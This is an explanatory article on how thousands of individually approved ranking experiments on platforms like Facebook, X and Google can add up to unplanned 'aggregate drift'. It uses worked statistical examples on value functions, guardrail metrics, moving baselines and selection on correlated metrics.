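# Aggregate drift from thousands of individually approved ranking experiments

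## How platforms test and launch ranking changes

A ranking system is the set of models and rules that decide which items a user of an online platform sees, and in what order. Facebook and X use one for their feeds, YouTube for its recommendations, and Google Search for its results page. Companies usually change these systems piece by piece and rarely rebuild them from scratch. They test changes through experiments, also called A/B tests, in which they give two versions of the system to randomly assigned groups of users and compare what the groups do. If a change does well enough, the company releases it to all users, which is called a launch. Large platforms run thousands of these tests a year.

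Aggregate drift occurs when many approved launches add up to a large change in what a ranking system in effect optimizes, without anyone having decided on the overall change. Whether that can happen, and whether anyone would notice, depends a good deal on how platforms test and launch changes.

### The value function

A Facebook user who opens the app may have more than a thousand posts waiting, according to *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), an account by three of the company's managers. The platform has to rank them within a second or so. The company may care about revenue, or about whether the user will still be around next year, but these goals are little help in choosing between two posts because there is no good way to measure how one small ranking decision affects a distant goal, as an essay on social media algorithms from the Knight First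 Amendment Institute explains. Clicks, likes and replies can be measured immediately for every post, so platforms train models to predict them and rank posts by the predictions.

The formula that turns the predictions into a ranking score is the value function. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

V(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

Here p₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u will take action 1, such as a like, on item i, and w₁ is the weight that people at the company choose for that action. The system computes V for every candidate item and sorts the items by V. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports, from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms, that the core of a ranking algorithm typically has this form. The full version often has hundreds more terms and adjustments.

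This example uses two posts and invented weights: 1 for a like, 3 for a reply and 5 for a share. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, and post B is an argument about parking.

| | Like | Reply | Share | Score with reply weight 3 | Score with reply weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The photo ranks first when the reply weight is 3, and the argument ranks first when it is 6. The two posts score the same at a weight of about 4.7. Changing the weight reverses their order even though the posts and the predictions about this user stay the same. The same weight applies to every pair of posts in every feed on the platform.

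Platforms seldom publish their real weights, but *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that X added its own to its published code on 13 August 2026. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's walkthrough of that code, the sum had about sixty terms. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the report term lowers that post's score for that viewer by 0.0234.

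One launch at X shows how much a modest-sounding change can affect such a sum. In July 2026, the company's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced "a small tweak" that makes a user's posts more visible to mutual follows (people who follow each other). In remarks quoted in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026), Bier said that the algorithm had been missing this information and that replies had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers. The August code appears to include the same change. According to JOPR, it gives an original post from a mutual follow a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. For a post with a 2% predicted chance of a reply, this raises the reply term from 0.10 to 0.40, whereas a 20% chance of a like adds 0.10.

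Weights also change often. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code with the help of an AI model, lists the weight on "not interested" as −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight in the sum would leave the order unchanged, so the larger penalty doesn't by itself show that X became stricter about unwanted posts. Over the same months, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so one "not interested" was worth about 86 likes in August and 79 in December. The weight of a reply between mutual follows stayed at 20, so the penalty shrank relative to likes but grew relative to those replies, and whether X became stricter depends on which weight is used for comparison.

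### What else a launch can change

The weights are the part of a ranking system that is easiest to explain, and probably a minority of launches touch them. A launch can also change:

- The models that make the predictions. A new model may be more accurate overall and still predict more replies for some kinds of post than the old one did, which moves those posts up with no change in any weight.
- The training data. Engineers choose how many months of behaviour a model learns from, and whether a click followed at once by the back button counts as a click.
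- The candidate sources, which supply the items that the value function then scores. Facebook, for instance, puts unseen posts from earlier sessions back into the pool, and also posts already seen that have since started a conversation among friends, as Lada and colleagues describe.
- Demotion rules, which lower the score of items that a classifier marks as, say, clickbait or probable misinformation.
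- Rules that apply after scoring. Many of these keep the feed varied. X multiplied the score of an author's second post in a feed by 0.625 and of the third by 0.4375, and it multiplied posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, JOPR found.

The size of a code change is a poor guide to the size of its effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay simulates a post spreading through a network by resharing. Reducing the chance that a user sees the post by 10% hardly affected its reach, but a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold. The exact figures are specific to that toy model, but they illustrate a good reason for platforms to test changes on real users rather than trust their intuition.

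### One change from proposal to launch

Suppose an engineer proposes raising the reply weight from 3 to 6, as in the table above, because they think replies mean more to people than likes do. Some platforms first run checks that don't involve users. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 719,326 search quality tests in 2023, in which outside raters judged results, and 124,942 side-by-side comparisons, in which raters saw results with and without a proposed change. The next stage is a live experiment, which Google usually starts with 0.1% of people.

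In the example, the platform draws a million users at random. Half of them get the new weight (the test group) and half keep the old one (the control group). Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including age, habits and how much they would have used the app anyway. The test then runs for a week or two, which is the usual time for launch decisions according to Cunningham and colleagues.

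The platform judges the result first by a launch metric, which a change must improve to be launched. Suppose this metric is time spent, and the control group averages 30.00 minutes a day while the test group averages 30.12. The effect of a change is how much it alters a metric compared with the same system without the change. The estimated effect here is +0.12 minutes, or 0.4%.

Two random groups would differ a little even if both had the same weights, so the next thing to know is how large a difference chance tends to produce. That is the standard error. It depends on how much users differ from one another (here, a standard deviation of 25 minutes) and on how many there are:

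standard error = √(25² / 500,000 + 25² / 500,000) = 0.05 minutes

The estimate for the reply weight is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which makes it statistically significant by convention. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors because a change with no effect would give a result that extreme in only 5% of tests. The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.02 to 0.22 minutes, so the true effect could well be a fifth of the estimate or nearly twice it. The platform would need four times as many users to halve the standard error.

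The platform then checks guardrail metrics, which a change must not visibly worsen. Suppose one of them is the share of users who hide at least one post during the test, and it is 4.00% in the control group and 4.05% in the test group. The difference of 0.05 percentage points has a standard error of 0.04 points. At about 1.3 standard errors, it is not statistically significant, so the change passes this check as well. But this is weak evidence that the change is harmless, because the data fit an increase of 0.1 points as well as they fit no effect. On a platform with a billion users, an increase of 0.1 points would mean a million more people hiding posts.

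People decide whether to launch a ranking change, and they don't rely on the metrics alone. At Google, experienced engineers and data scientists review the data on every proposed change to Search before they approve it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, likewise describes estimated effects as one of several inputs, alongside judgments about benefits and drawbacks that the metrics leave out. Approval therefore usually means that informed people looked at evidence about a particular change and approved it.

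The engineer changed the value of a reply, but the test was decided by time spent. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can have an objective: the predictions inside the value function, the metrics that decide launches, the goals of a team over six to twelve months, and the figures top management watches, such as revenue or daily active users. The claims that a platform optimizes for replies and that it optimizes for time spent can therefore both be right, because they can refer to different levels.

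After the launch, every user has a reply weight of 6, including the former control group. The next proposal, perhaps a new model for predicting shares, goes up against a system that already contains the change. Write S₀ for the system at the start of the year and c₁, c₂ and so on for the changes that launch:

- test 1 compares S₀ + c₁ with S₀, and after the launch the system is S₁ = S₀ + c₁
- test 2 compares S₁ + c₂ with S₁, and after the launch the system is S₂ = S₁ + c₂
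- test 500 compares S₄₉₉ + c₅₀₀ with S₄₉₉

Testing each change against the latest version is called using a moving baseline. This is sensible because reviewers are deciding whether the change improves on what users have now. But no test in the series compares S₅₀₀ with S₀. For that comparison, a platform needs a holdout, a random group of users who receive none of the launches in a whole set.

### Many tests at once

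A platform that ran one two-week test at a time could run 26 a year. Splitting users among simultaneous tests allows more, but each test then has fewer users and a larger standard error. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (O'Brien and Tang, 2011) describes how Google avoided this tradeoff by including the same search or user in several experiments at once.

Platforms can run many experiments at once by sorting them into layers. Each user is in at most one experiment per layer, and assignments in different layers are independent. To assign users, the system might combine each user's ID with the layer's name, convert the result into an effectively random number, and use that number to pick the group. With 40 layers of 20 experiments each, 800 experiments can run at the same time. Each experiment has 5% of all users, and each user is in 40 experiments.

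Assigning users independently in each layer keeps the comparisons fair. If another layer is testing a new video model on some users, those users make up nearly the same share of the reply test's two groups. The video model's effect on average time spent therefore cancels out when the groups are compared, leaving the effect of the reply weight averaged over users with and without the new video model. If engineers expect two changes to clash, they can put both in one layer so that no user gets the two together, but this depends on anticipating the clash.

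The numbers in that example are plausible. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* reports on a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, more than 800 of which were active as of June 2025.

### How many tests, and how many launches

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. The public figures they collected include more than 25,000 a year for the travel site Booking.com, about 100,000 for Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" for Meta. These totals cover all kinds of tests, including those on prices, notifications and page design as well as ranking. Tests typically last from three days to three months. A social media platform may need less than a week, but a travel site needs longer because it has to wait for people to book trips. A 2019 survey of 13 organizations, cited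 in the paper, found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

If a company tested 10,000 changes that had no effect, using the conventional 5% significance threshold, about 500 would still show statistically significant results by chance. Half of those, about 250, would look like improvements.

Much less is known about launches than about experiments, except at Google Search. Google lists 16,871 live traffic experiments and 4,781 launches for 2023. Its figures for 2016, which Search Engine Land reported in *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, were 9,800 experiments and 1,653 launches. Dividing launches by experiments does not give a pass rate, because a single launch can take several experiments and the totals do not show how many launches had a live test. Also, not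 every Search launch is a ranking change. Sigerson and colleagues give no launch counts for any platform, and Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube do not appear to publish any. Outsiders can partly follow X's changes through its public code, but the code does not show how a change performed in its test.

The Google figure for 2023 works out to 13 launches a day, so about 180 other changes go out to everyone during a two-week test of a single change. Both the test group and the control group receive them, which keeps the comparison fair, but by the time the tested change launches, the system differs slightly from the one on which the test began.

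## What counts as aggregate drift

A year of launches can leave a platform with a ranking system that sorts posts very differently from the one it had in January. This counts as aggregate drift if:

- what the system in effect optimizes has changed a lot
- many launches produced the change, each of them passed the company's usual approval, and no single one accounts for most of the total
- nobody decided on the total, either by planning it or by looking at it later and choosing to keep it

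The words "in effect" matter because a new prediction model can move arguments up the feed while the weights in the code stay the same, so it is safer to look at how the system orders posts. An analyst could have the January and December versions rank the same posts for the same users. The analyst would then estimate how likely those users really were to like, reply to or share each post, and find the weights on these actions that best reproduce each version's order. If a reply counts as much as 3 likes in the January order and 8 in the December order, the system in effect optimizes something different, even if the weights in the code are the same.

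How much change counts as "a lot" is a matter of judgment. A sensible test is whether the people who approve launches would have wanted a separate discussion if someone had proposed the whole change at once.

Small steps can pass that threshold fairly quickly. The friend's holiday photo and the argument about parking swap places when the reply weight reaches about 4.7. If the weight starts at 3 and each launch raises it by 1%, the 45th launch puts the argument on top. After 100 launches the weight is 8.1, though no reviewer has seen a change of more than 1%.

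This definition includes both harmful and beneficial drift. A hundred launches could turn a bad feed into a good one without anyone having chosen that result.

### What stays fixed while the system drifts

A company can keep its goals and still end up with a different ranking system. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective, which shows where the change can occur.

| Level | How the company uses it | Typical metrics |
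|---|---|---|
| Company goals | Management tracks them for the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking content |
| Holdout goals | Teams pursue them over 6 to 12 months and measure progress against a holdout | Effect on daily active users, views and quality |
| Launch metrics | Reviewers consult them after a test of one or two weeks | Effect on clicks, views and quality |
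| Value function | The system computes it for every candidate item | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

Drift typically happens in the bottom row while the other three stay the same. In December the company still wants daily active users, and reviewers still check time spent, but a reply now counts as much as 8 likes instead of 3.

A change in the value function can count as drift even though the value function is only a means, and the company ought to change it whenever a better one turns up. This is because the higher levels don't determine the value function, as far as anyone can measure. Finding the weights that maximize long-term retention would take many large and long experiments, so according to Cunningham and colleagues platforms can explore only a small part of the possible combinations. Ordinary usage data give more precise estimates, but hidden differences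 between users bias them. Several quite different value functions may therefore look equally good to the company while showing people different posts. Which one it ends up with can depend on what engineers happened to propose, and in what order.

Launch metrics can also drift if teams add one after a bad quarter and stop looking at another. Company goals are less likely to drift because somebody has to write them down.

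### Changes that resemble drift

A large change made in many steps can still be deliberate. Facebook's parent company, Meta, deliberately reduced the visibility of news over several years. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, followed 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organizations and found that reactions to them fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose by 78%. The decline was far larger than any that followed Facebook's better-known changes of 2018 and 2020. It came in stages, but Meta had announced a policy of showing less political content, and reactions to news recovered in 2025 after it dropped the policy.

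A platform can also get too much of something it chose in a single decision. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube ranked videos until 2012 by how likely people were to click on them, which encouraged misleading thumbnails. The problem came from one decision, and YouTube addressed it with another, to rank by watch time. Drift can also involve a flawed metric, but its damage comes from many launches, so there is no single decision to reverse.

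Random fluctuation is easier to rule out. The share of arguments in a feed rises and falls with the news but usually returns to its earlier level. The effects of launches persist, so they can add up to drift even without a common direction, though drift grows much faster with one. If each of 100 launches moves the value of a reply up or down by 1% at random, that value typically ends about 10% from where it started (√100 × 1%). If every launch raises it by 1%, it ends 170% higher.

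A change in what users do is the hardest case to separate from drift. If people start replying more to arguments, models trained on their behaviour will predict more replies, and the same value function will show more arguments. The company can check for this by retraining the January system on current data and letting it rank posts for current users. If it shows as many arguments as the December system, the launches didn't cause the increase. Without such a comparison, even the company may be unable to tell. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017, and that a data scientist there wrote three years later that the teams studying the decline had never really worked out the cause.

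### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

That decline led Facebook to change its ranking, a change critics often cite as an example of an algorithm getting out of control. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher (Mosseri, 2018). He also warned publishers that their reach might fall. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family.

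Staff had built the metric behind this, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, in little more than a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments to see whether the people who wrote them would post more. The resulting weights changed several times.

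| Date | Weights |
|---|---|
| First half of 2018 | Like 1; reaction emoji or reshare without text 5; event RSVP 15; "significant" comment, message or reshare 30 |
| First half of 2020 | Reshare cut to 1.5; comments stay high |
| By September 2020 | "Angry" reaction at 1.5 |
| Planned for about 1 October 2020 | "Angry" reaction 0; deleted and single-character comments no longer count |
| 2021 | For political posts, predicted comments and shares no longer raise a post's rank |

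Facebook gave a like 1 point and a "significant" reshare 30, meaning one with a photo, a video or at least about five different words. A plain reshare got 5, although the figure of 30 is often repeated as if it applied to all reshares. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A substantial comment, which started at 30 points, was therefore worth 9 if it came from a stranger.

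MSI came to be used at three of the four levels. Its weights went into the value function, the News Feed team adopted it as its goal, and reviewers used it to judge launches. An internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a test of three ways to slow the spread of inflammatory posts in high-risk countries, and lists MSI and sessions (visits to the app) among the "core growth metrics" staff would use to evaluate them. Only the company's own goals, such as the number of daily users, did not change.

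By those goals the change went well at first. A research note from November 2019 called it "beneficial for most metrics" through 2018, including daily users and revenue, Metz reports. The problems appeared elsewhere, and early:

- In April 2018, Facebook found that reliance on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had picked out 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video.
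- In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.
- In November 2018, a researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites.
- In April 2019, researchers reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

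These findings vary in strength. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and parties have an interest in blaming the algorithm. A former Facebook employee interviewed in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cautioned that many of the leaked documents are casual posts by staff who had no part in the decisions. Facebook defended itself in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, saying that research had driven the change, that the company had kept refining it, and that one platform's ranking cannot explain a polarization that began in the US decades before social media. This is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook divided society, but it doesn't address whether the feed had come to favour posts that provoke people.

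Most of this was a central decision by Facebook, not aggregate drift. Leaders chose the goal and announced it, staff wrote the weights into one formula, and according to a spokeswoman, the company tested it at three strengths before launch. Facebook failed to foresee some of the results.

In 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing "downstream MSI", which raised posts that were likely to gather comments and shares as they were reshared. Facebook was already removing it for political and health posts. In a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider removal but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". When a chief executive knows about a tradeoff and keeps the current setting, the result is a decision rather than aggregate drift.

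The ordinary launches between 2018 and 2020 are one of two parts of the story that come closer to drift. MSI was among the metrics that decided launches, so any of them could have moved the feed slightly towards posts that start quarrels without changing a ranking weight, for example through a better comment model or a new source of candidates. The reporting on the leaked documents does not separate the effect of these launches from that of the 2018 decision. Facebook may have been able to measure some of their effect, because *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists a document about surveys of a 2018 ranking holdout.

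The other is the series of repairs. With reshares cut to 1.5 and comments still high, comments outweighed every other interaction by a wide margin in early 2020. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that this probably helped divisive posts again, because they reliably attract comments, though its author could not confirm it. There is no sign that anyone intended comments to dominate the feed. That resulted from the cut to reshares, which had its own good reason. But a few revisions by a central team are very different from hundreds of separate launches, and staff considered at least some of the details closely. Before setting the "angry" reaction to zero, they asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

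### From approved steps to an approved system

In May 2018 a Facebook employee gave a presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" The answer was "Probably", and the employee added that so many experiments and launches had shown the value of ranking that colleagues often took it "as an article of faith", as Cameron and colleagues report. There is a real argument behind that faith. It says that a system whose every change was approved is itself approved, and it has four premises:

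1. Each change beat its predecessor in a fair test.
2. "Better" carries over from step to step, so if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.
3. The metrics capture what matters.
4. The test shows the lasting effect at full scale.

If each version beat the last and "better" carries over from one comparison to the next, then version 500 beats version 0 on the metrics. If the metrics capture what matters, version 500 is also better in fact. And if a two-week test on some of the users shows the lasting effect on all of them, the improvement holds outside the experiment too. If any premise fails, the conclusion no longer follows, though it could still be true. Even if all four hold, the argument shows only that reviewers would have good reason to accept the whole change if someone presented it to them, not that anyone did.

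The best-supported claim platforms can make is that each change beat its predecessor, though some useless changes pass by luck. It is harder to be sure that the metrics capture what matters, because a launch can have side effects that nobody measures. The same employee pointed out that with good ranking, accepting a distant acquaintance as a friend has almost no downside, because their posts will seldom appear. This, the employee said, had changed what friending means. A two-week test of a new model wouldn't detect that change. Tests can also miss effects that take months to appear or that depend on other launches.

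The claim that "better" carries over looks safest of all, almost a matter of logic. It is true of any single number. It need not be true when reviewers weigh several metrics, as these three versions of a feed show:

| Version | Comments | Time spent | Survey rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the platform launches any change that wins on at least two of the three metrics. B beats A on comments and time spent. C beats B on comments and the survey rating. Then someone proposes A as a new idea, and it beats C on time spent and the survey rating. After three approved launches, the platform is back at A. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, in which a majority prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

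A series of launches can do worse than return the system to where it started. Suppose there are three metrics, and each launch raises two of them by 1 point and lowers the third by 3, with a different metric falling each time. The system moves from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, −3), then to (2, −2, −2), then to (−1, −1, −1). Each launch improved two of the three metrics, but after three launches all of them are lower than at the start.

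### How far real launch rules allow this

A company could rule out cycles by combining its metrics into one score with fixed weights. With equal weights, A, B and C all score 6, so none would replace another. Other fixed weights can't produce a cycle either, because A, B and C would each still have a single numerical score. But Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) write in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that such a score takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that one score may not be enough for a large company with varied businesses.

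Their paper sets out the rule used at Spotify, the music service where they work. The rule recommends a launch if at least one success metric has improved, every guardrail metric is within a tolerated loss, no monitored metric has got significantly worse, and the experiment itself ran properly. This is much stricter than winning on two of three metrics. In the cycle above, every launch loses 2 points on some metric, so a guardrail on each metric with a tolerance below 2 would block them all. If guardrails allowed no true loss, no metric could fall, and each version would be better than all earlier ones.

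Real guardrails have to allow for some loss, because no test can show that a loss is exactly zero. For example, three Spotify teams, responsible for music, podcasts and audiobooks, might have a tolerated loss of 1% and a standard error of 0.3% on each metric. Spotify's tests look for a change in one direction only, so the conventional threshold for significance is 1.645 standard errors, or 0.49% here. A launch that raises a team's own metric by 0.6% and lowers the other two by 0.4% passes, because the gain is significant, the losses aren't, and even the pessimistic estimate of each loss, 0.4% + 0.49% = 0.89%, is below 1%. After one such launch from each team, every metric has been multiplied by 1.006 × 0.996 × 0.996 = 0.998, a fall of 0.2%. After 100 rounds, all three are about 18% lower.

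This takes some bad luck, since most changes presumably don't trade one metric against the others so neatly. With chance errors, only about a quarter of the proposed launches in the example would pass, so the teams would need around 1,200 proposals to get 300 through. But the rule would not stop them, because with a moving baseline every launch gets the full tolerance again.

Medical researchers call this kind of drift "bio-creep". In a non-inferiority trial, they test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* that bio-creep occurs when a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the standard for the next trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. A review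 of migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress*, recommends tying the tolerated loss at least partly to the original drug's results against placebo, so that the comparison doesn't start afresh with each generation. Ranking launches face a tougher test than these drugs in one respect, since they usually have to improve something as well as avoid harm.

Variation in the launch rule may be a bigger problem than the rule itself. Schultzberg and colleagues write that in large organizations, teams often differ substantially in how they decide on launches, and that these decision processes are seldom transparent. Their framework can require every experiment to protect certain company metrics while letting each team choose which metrics it will try to improve. "Better" can then mean more music minutes in one launch and more podcast minutes in the next, with no meaning common to both.

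What counts as an improvement can also change over time. When Facebook introduced meaningful social interactions (MSI) in 2018, Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Before then, a launch that brought in more video at the expense of comments could count as an improvement if it raised time spent, and afterwards a launch that reversed that change could count as an improvement too.

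## How selecting for one metric moves the others

Even if a company uses one launch metric all year, its launches can still change things that the metric leaves out. This is a problem for the premise that the metrics capture what matters. Probably nobody at a platform believes that premise literally. Staff know that time spent doesn't measure whether the posts were any good, but they can still hope that some launches will help whatever the metrics leave out a little, others will hurt it a little, and the effects will roughly cancel.

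If a change's effect on the launch metric is unrelated to its effect on another outcome, the effects on that other outcome roughly cancel out across many launches. But if changes that raise time spent also tend to bring in worse posts, a company that selects for time spent also selects for lower quality, unintentionally and usually without seeing the decline in any single test.

### The expected shift per launch

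In the examples below, the launch metric, A, is time spent, and the other outcome, B, is the share of viewing that goes to posts a classifier rates as good quality. Every proposed change has true effects on A and B that nobody knows exactly. The standard deviations σ_A and σ_B measure how widely the effects on A and B vary across the year's proposals. The correlation between the two effects, ρ, runs from −1 to 1. If it is negative, changes that do more for A tend to do worse on B.

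We assume for now that the average proposal has no effect on either metric. If we knew each proposal's true effects, we could plot its effect on B against its effect on A. The best-fitting straight line would pass through the origin with a slope of ρ × σ_B / σ_A. With equal spreads (σ_A = σ_B) and a correlation ρ of −0.4, proposals that raise A by 0.10% lower B by 0.04% on average, although many lie well above or below the line.

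The company launches the proposals with high estimated effects on A. Each estimate is the true effect plus a chance error, and the chance error has no connection with what the proposal truly does to B. The launched changes therefore lie further to the right than the rest, but as a group they still centre on the line:

expected shift in B per launch = ρ × (σ_B / σ_A) × mean true effect on A among launches

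This holds whether or not the company measures B. If the average proposal leaves A unchanged but lowers B, that loss adds to the effect of selecting on A. *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (Cunningham, 2023) derives a more general version, in which a change or a post has to pass a threshold on a weighted sum of two metrics. When the second metric has zero weight, this version reduces to the formula above.

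After n launches, the expected shift is n times as large. There is also a random part, because the launched changes are scattered around their average:

total change in B ≈ n × expected shift per launch ± √n × spread of the effects on B among launches

The random part grows only with the square root of n because launches with unusually good and unusually bad effects on B partly offset each other. Four times as many launches give four times the expected shift but only twice the random part. Luck therefore decides what happens to B over a handful of launches, and the correlation decides what happens over hundreds. (Adding up effects in this way assumes that no launch alters the effect of another.)

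### 2,400 tests and 200 launches

Suppose the true effects on A and B each have a spread of 0.05%, with a correlation of −0.4, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05%. Using the earlier figures for time spent (an average of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 25), this standard error requires about 5.6 million users per group. That is a realistic size for a large company. The median experiment in the Netflix programme that Chou (2026) describes in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* has about 5 million.

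A change launches if its estimated effect on A is more than 0.098%, which is 1.96 standard errors above zero. The company runs 2,400 tests.

1. The estimates vary more than the true effects do, because chance error adds to their spread: √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.0707%.
2. The threshold is therefore 0.098 / 0.0707 = 1.386 spreads above zero. In a normal distribution, 8.3% of values lie beyond that point, so 2,400 tests produce about 200 launches.
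3. The average estimate among the launched changes is 0.130%. Half of the variance in the estimates is real and half is chance, so on average only half of an estimate is real. The mean true gain in A is 0.065%, and the rest is an overestimate.
4. The expected shift in B is −0.4 × (0.05 / 0.05) × 0.065% = −0.026% per launch.

Over 200 launches, the effects add up to a 13.0% gain in A and a 5.2% loss in B. Compounding them gives +13.9% and −5.1%. If 60% of viewing went to good posts in January, about 57% goes to them in December.

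Chou's formula for the expected return on one metric when a company launches on another gives the same total in fewer steps. It divides the covariance of the true effects (−0.4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = −0.0010) by the standard deviation of the estimates (0.0707), then multiplies by the height of the normal curve at the threshold (0.153). The result is −0.00216% per test, or −5.2% for 2,400 tests.

| Launches | Expected change in B | Typical size of the random part |
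|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.026% | 0.05% |
| 4 | −0.10% | 0.10% |
| 25 | −0.65% | 0.24% |
| 100 | −2.6% | 0.5% |
| 200 | −5.2% | 0.7% |

For a single launch, the random part is nearly twice the expected loss, and about three in ten launches raise B. The average loss is half a standard error, so a reviewer who looked at 200 launches one at a time could say of each that there was no evidence of harm to quality, and would usually be right.

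Running larger tests makes this worse if the company looks only at A. With four times as many users per test, the standard error falls to 0.025%, more of the small gains in A become significant, and about 460 changes launch instead of 200. A then rises by 29% and B falls by 12%. Chou found something similar in simulations of a company that launches on a proxy, a sensitive metric used in place of the one it cares about. Unless the two metrics were perfectly aligned, a change with no true effect on the metric that mattered was more likely to launch after a larger experiment, because the larger experiment measured the proxy more precisely. Real effects probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, but the main conclusions held when Chou repeated the simulations with such effects.

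### What a guardrail on B catches

B can still fall even if the company measures it and makes it a guardrail metric. Suppose the company blocks any launch whose estimated effect on B is significantly negative, meaning below −0.098%. This rule blocks about 15% of the 200 launches, but the other 170 or so together still lower B by nearly 3%.

The guardrail blocks so few changes because the typical loss is small relative to the noise. A change that lowers B by 0.026%, the average among launches, has a 7% or 8% chance of showing a significant loss. The guardrail mostly catches changes with much larger losses and changes that noise makes look worse than they are. To catch an average loss four times out of five, the company would need a standard error of about 0.009%, which requires 29 times as many users, or around 160 million in each group.

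Even this calculation overstates how well the guardrail works, because it assumes the chance errors in A and B are independent. A company usually measures both metrics on the same users, so a test group that happens to contain more people who like the app may do better on both for reasons unrelated to the change. Changes with lucky estimates on A are more likely to pass, and their estimates on B will tend to be lucky too. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the average launched change appears to raise B by 0.007% but actually lowers it by 0.026%, and the guardrail blocks only 7% of launches.

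| Launch rule | Launches | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 199 | +13% | −5.2% |
| A, with a guardrail on B | 169 | +11% | −2.8% |
| The same, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 185 | +12% | −3.9% |
| A only, four times the users | 457 | +29% | −11.7% |
| A, with a guardrail on B, four times the users | 306 | +18% | −0.9% |
| A, with a guardrail on a survey | 193 | +13% | −5.0% |

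Guardrails can work if the tests are large enough. With four times the users, the guardrail blocks a third of the launches and B falls by less than 1%. Without the guardrail, the extra users more than double the fall in B.

In the last row, B can be measured only by a survey, and one user in a hundred answers it, so the standard error is ten times as large, at 0.5%. The guardrail blocks about 3% of launches, nearly all of them because of random noise, and B falls almost as far as it would with no guardrail.

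The survey case matters because many of the outcomes people worry about are of this kind. Two platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they use satisfaction surveys to evaluate launches or long-term progress, and workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes move such surveys too little to detect reliably. Even Facebook's switch to meaningful social interactions, far larger than an ordinary launch, had barely significant or non-significant effects on several measures of satisfaction with the feed. A 2020 Facebook document called such metrics "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". That is a reasonable judgment about any single decision, but if reviewers ignore a metric because it is noisy, only its correlation with A determines how it moves.

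With a moving baseline, the guardrail never detects the accumulated loss, because by December B is nearly 3% lower in both the test and control groups. Bio-creep in drug trials is a fairly close parallel, since researchers often run non-inferiority trials on drugs that have some other advantage, such as fewer side effects or a lower price. That advantage corresponds to A, and effectiveness to B.

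A guardrail that vetoes only statistically significant losses tends to pass small, noisy tests, because almost no loss in them reaches significance. A non-inferiority trial is stricter in this respect, because it must show that the loss is within a tolerated limit, which a small, noisy trial usually can't do. Spotify's rule also sets tolerated losses, so it doesn't have this weakness.

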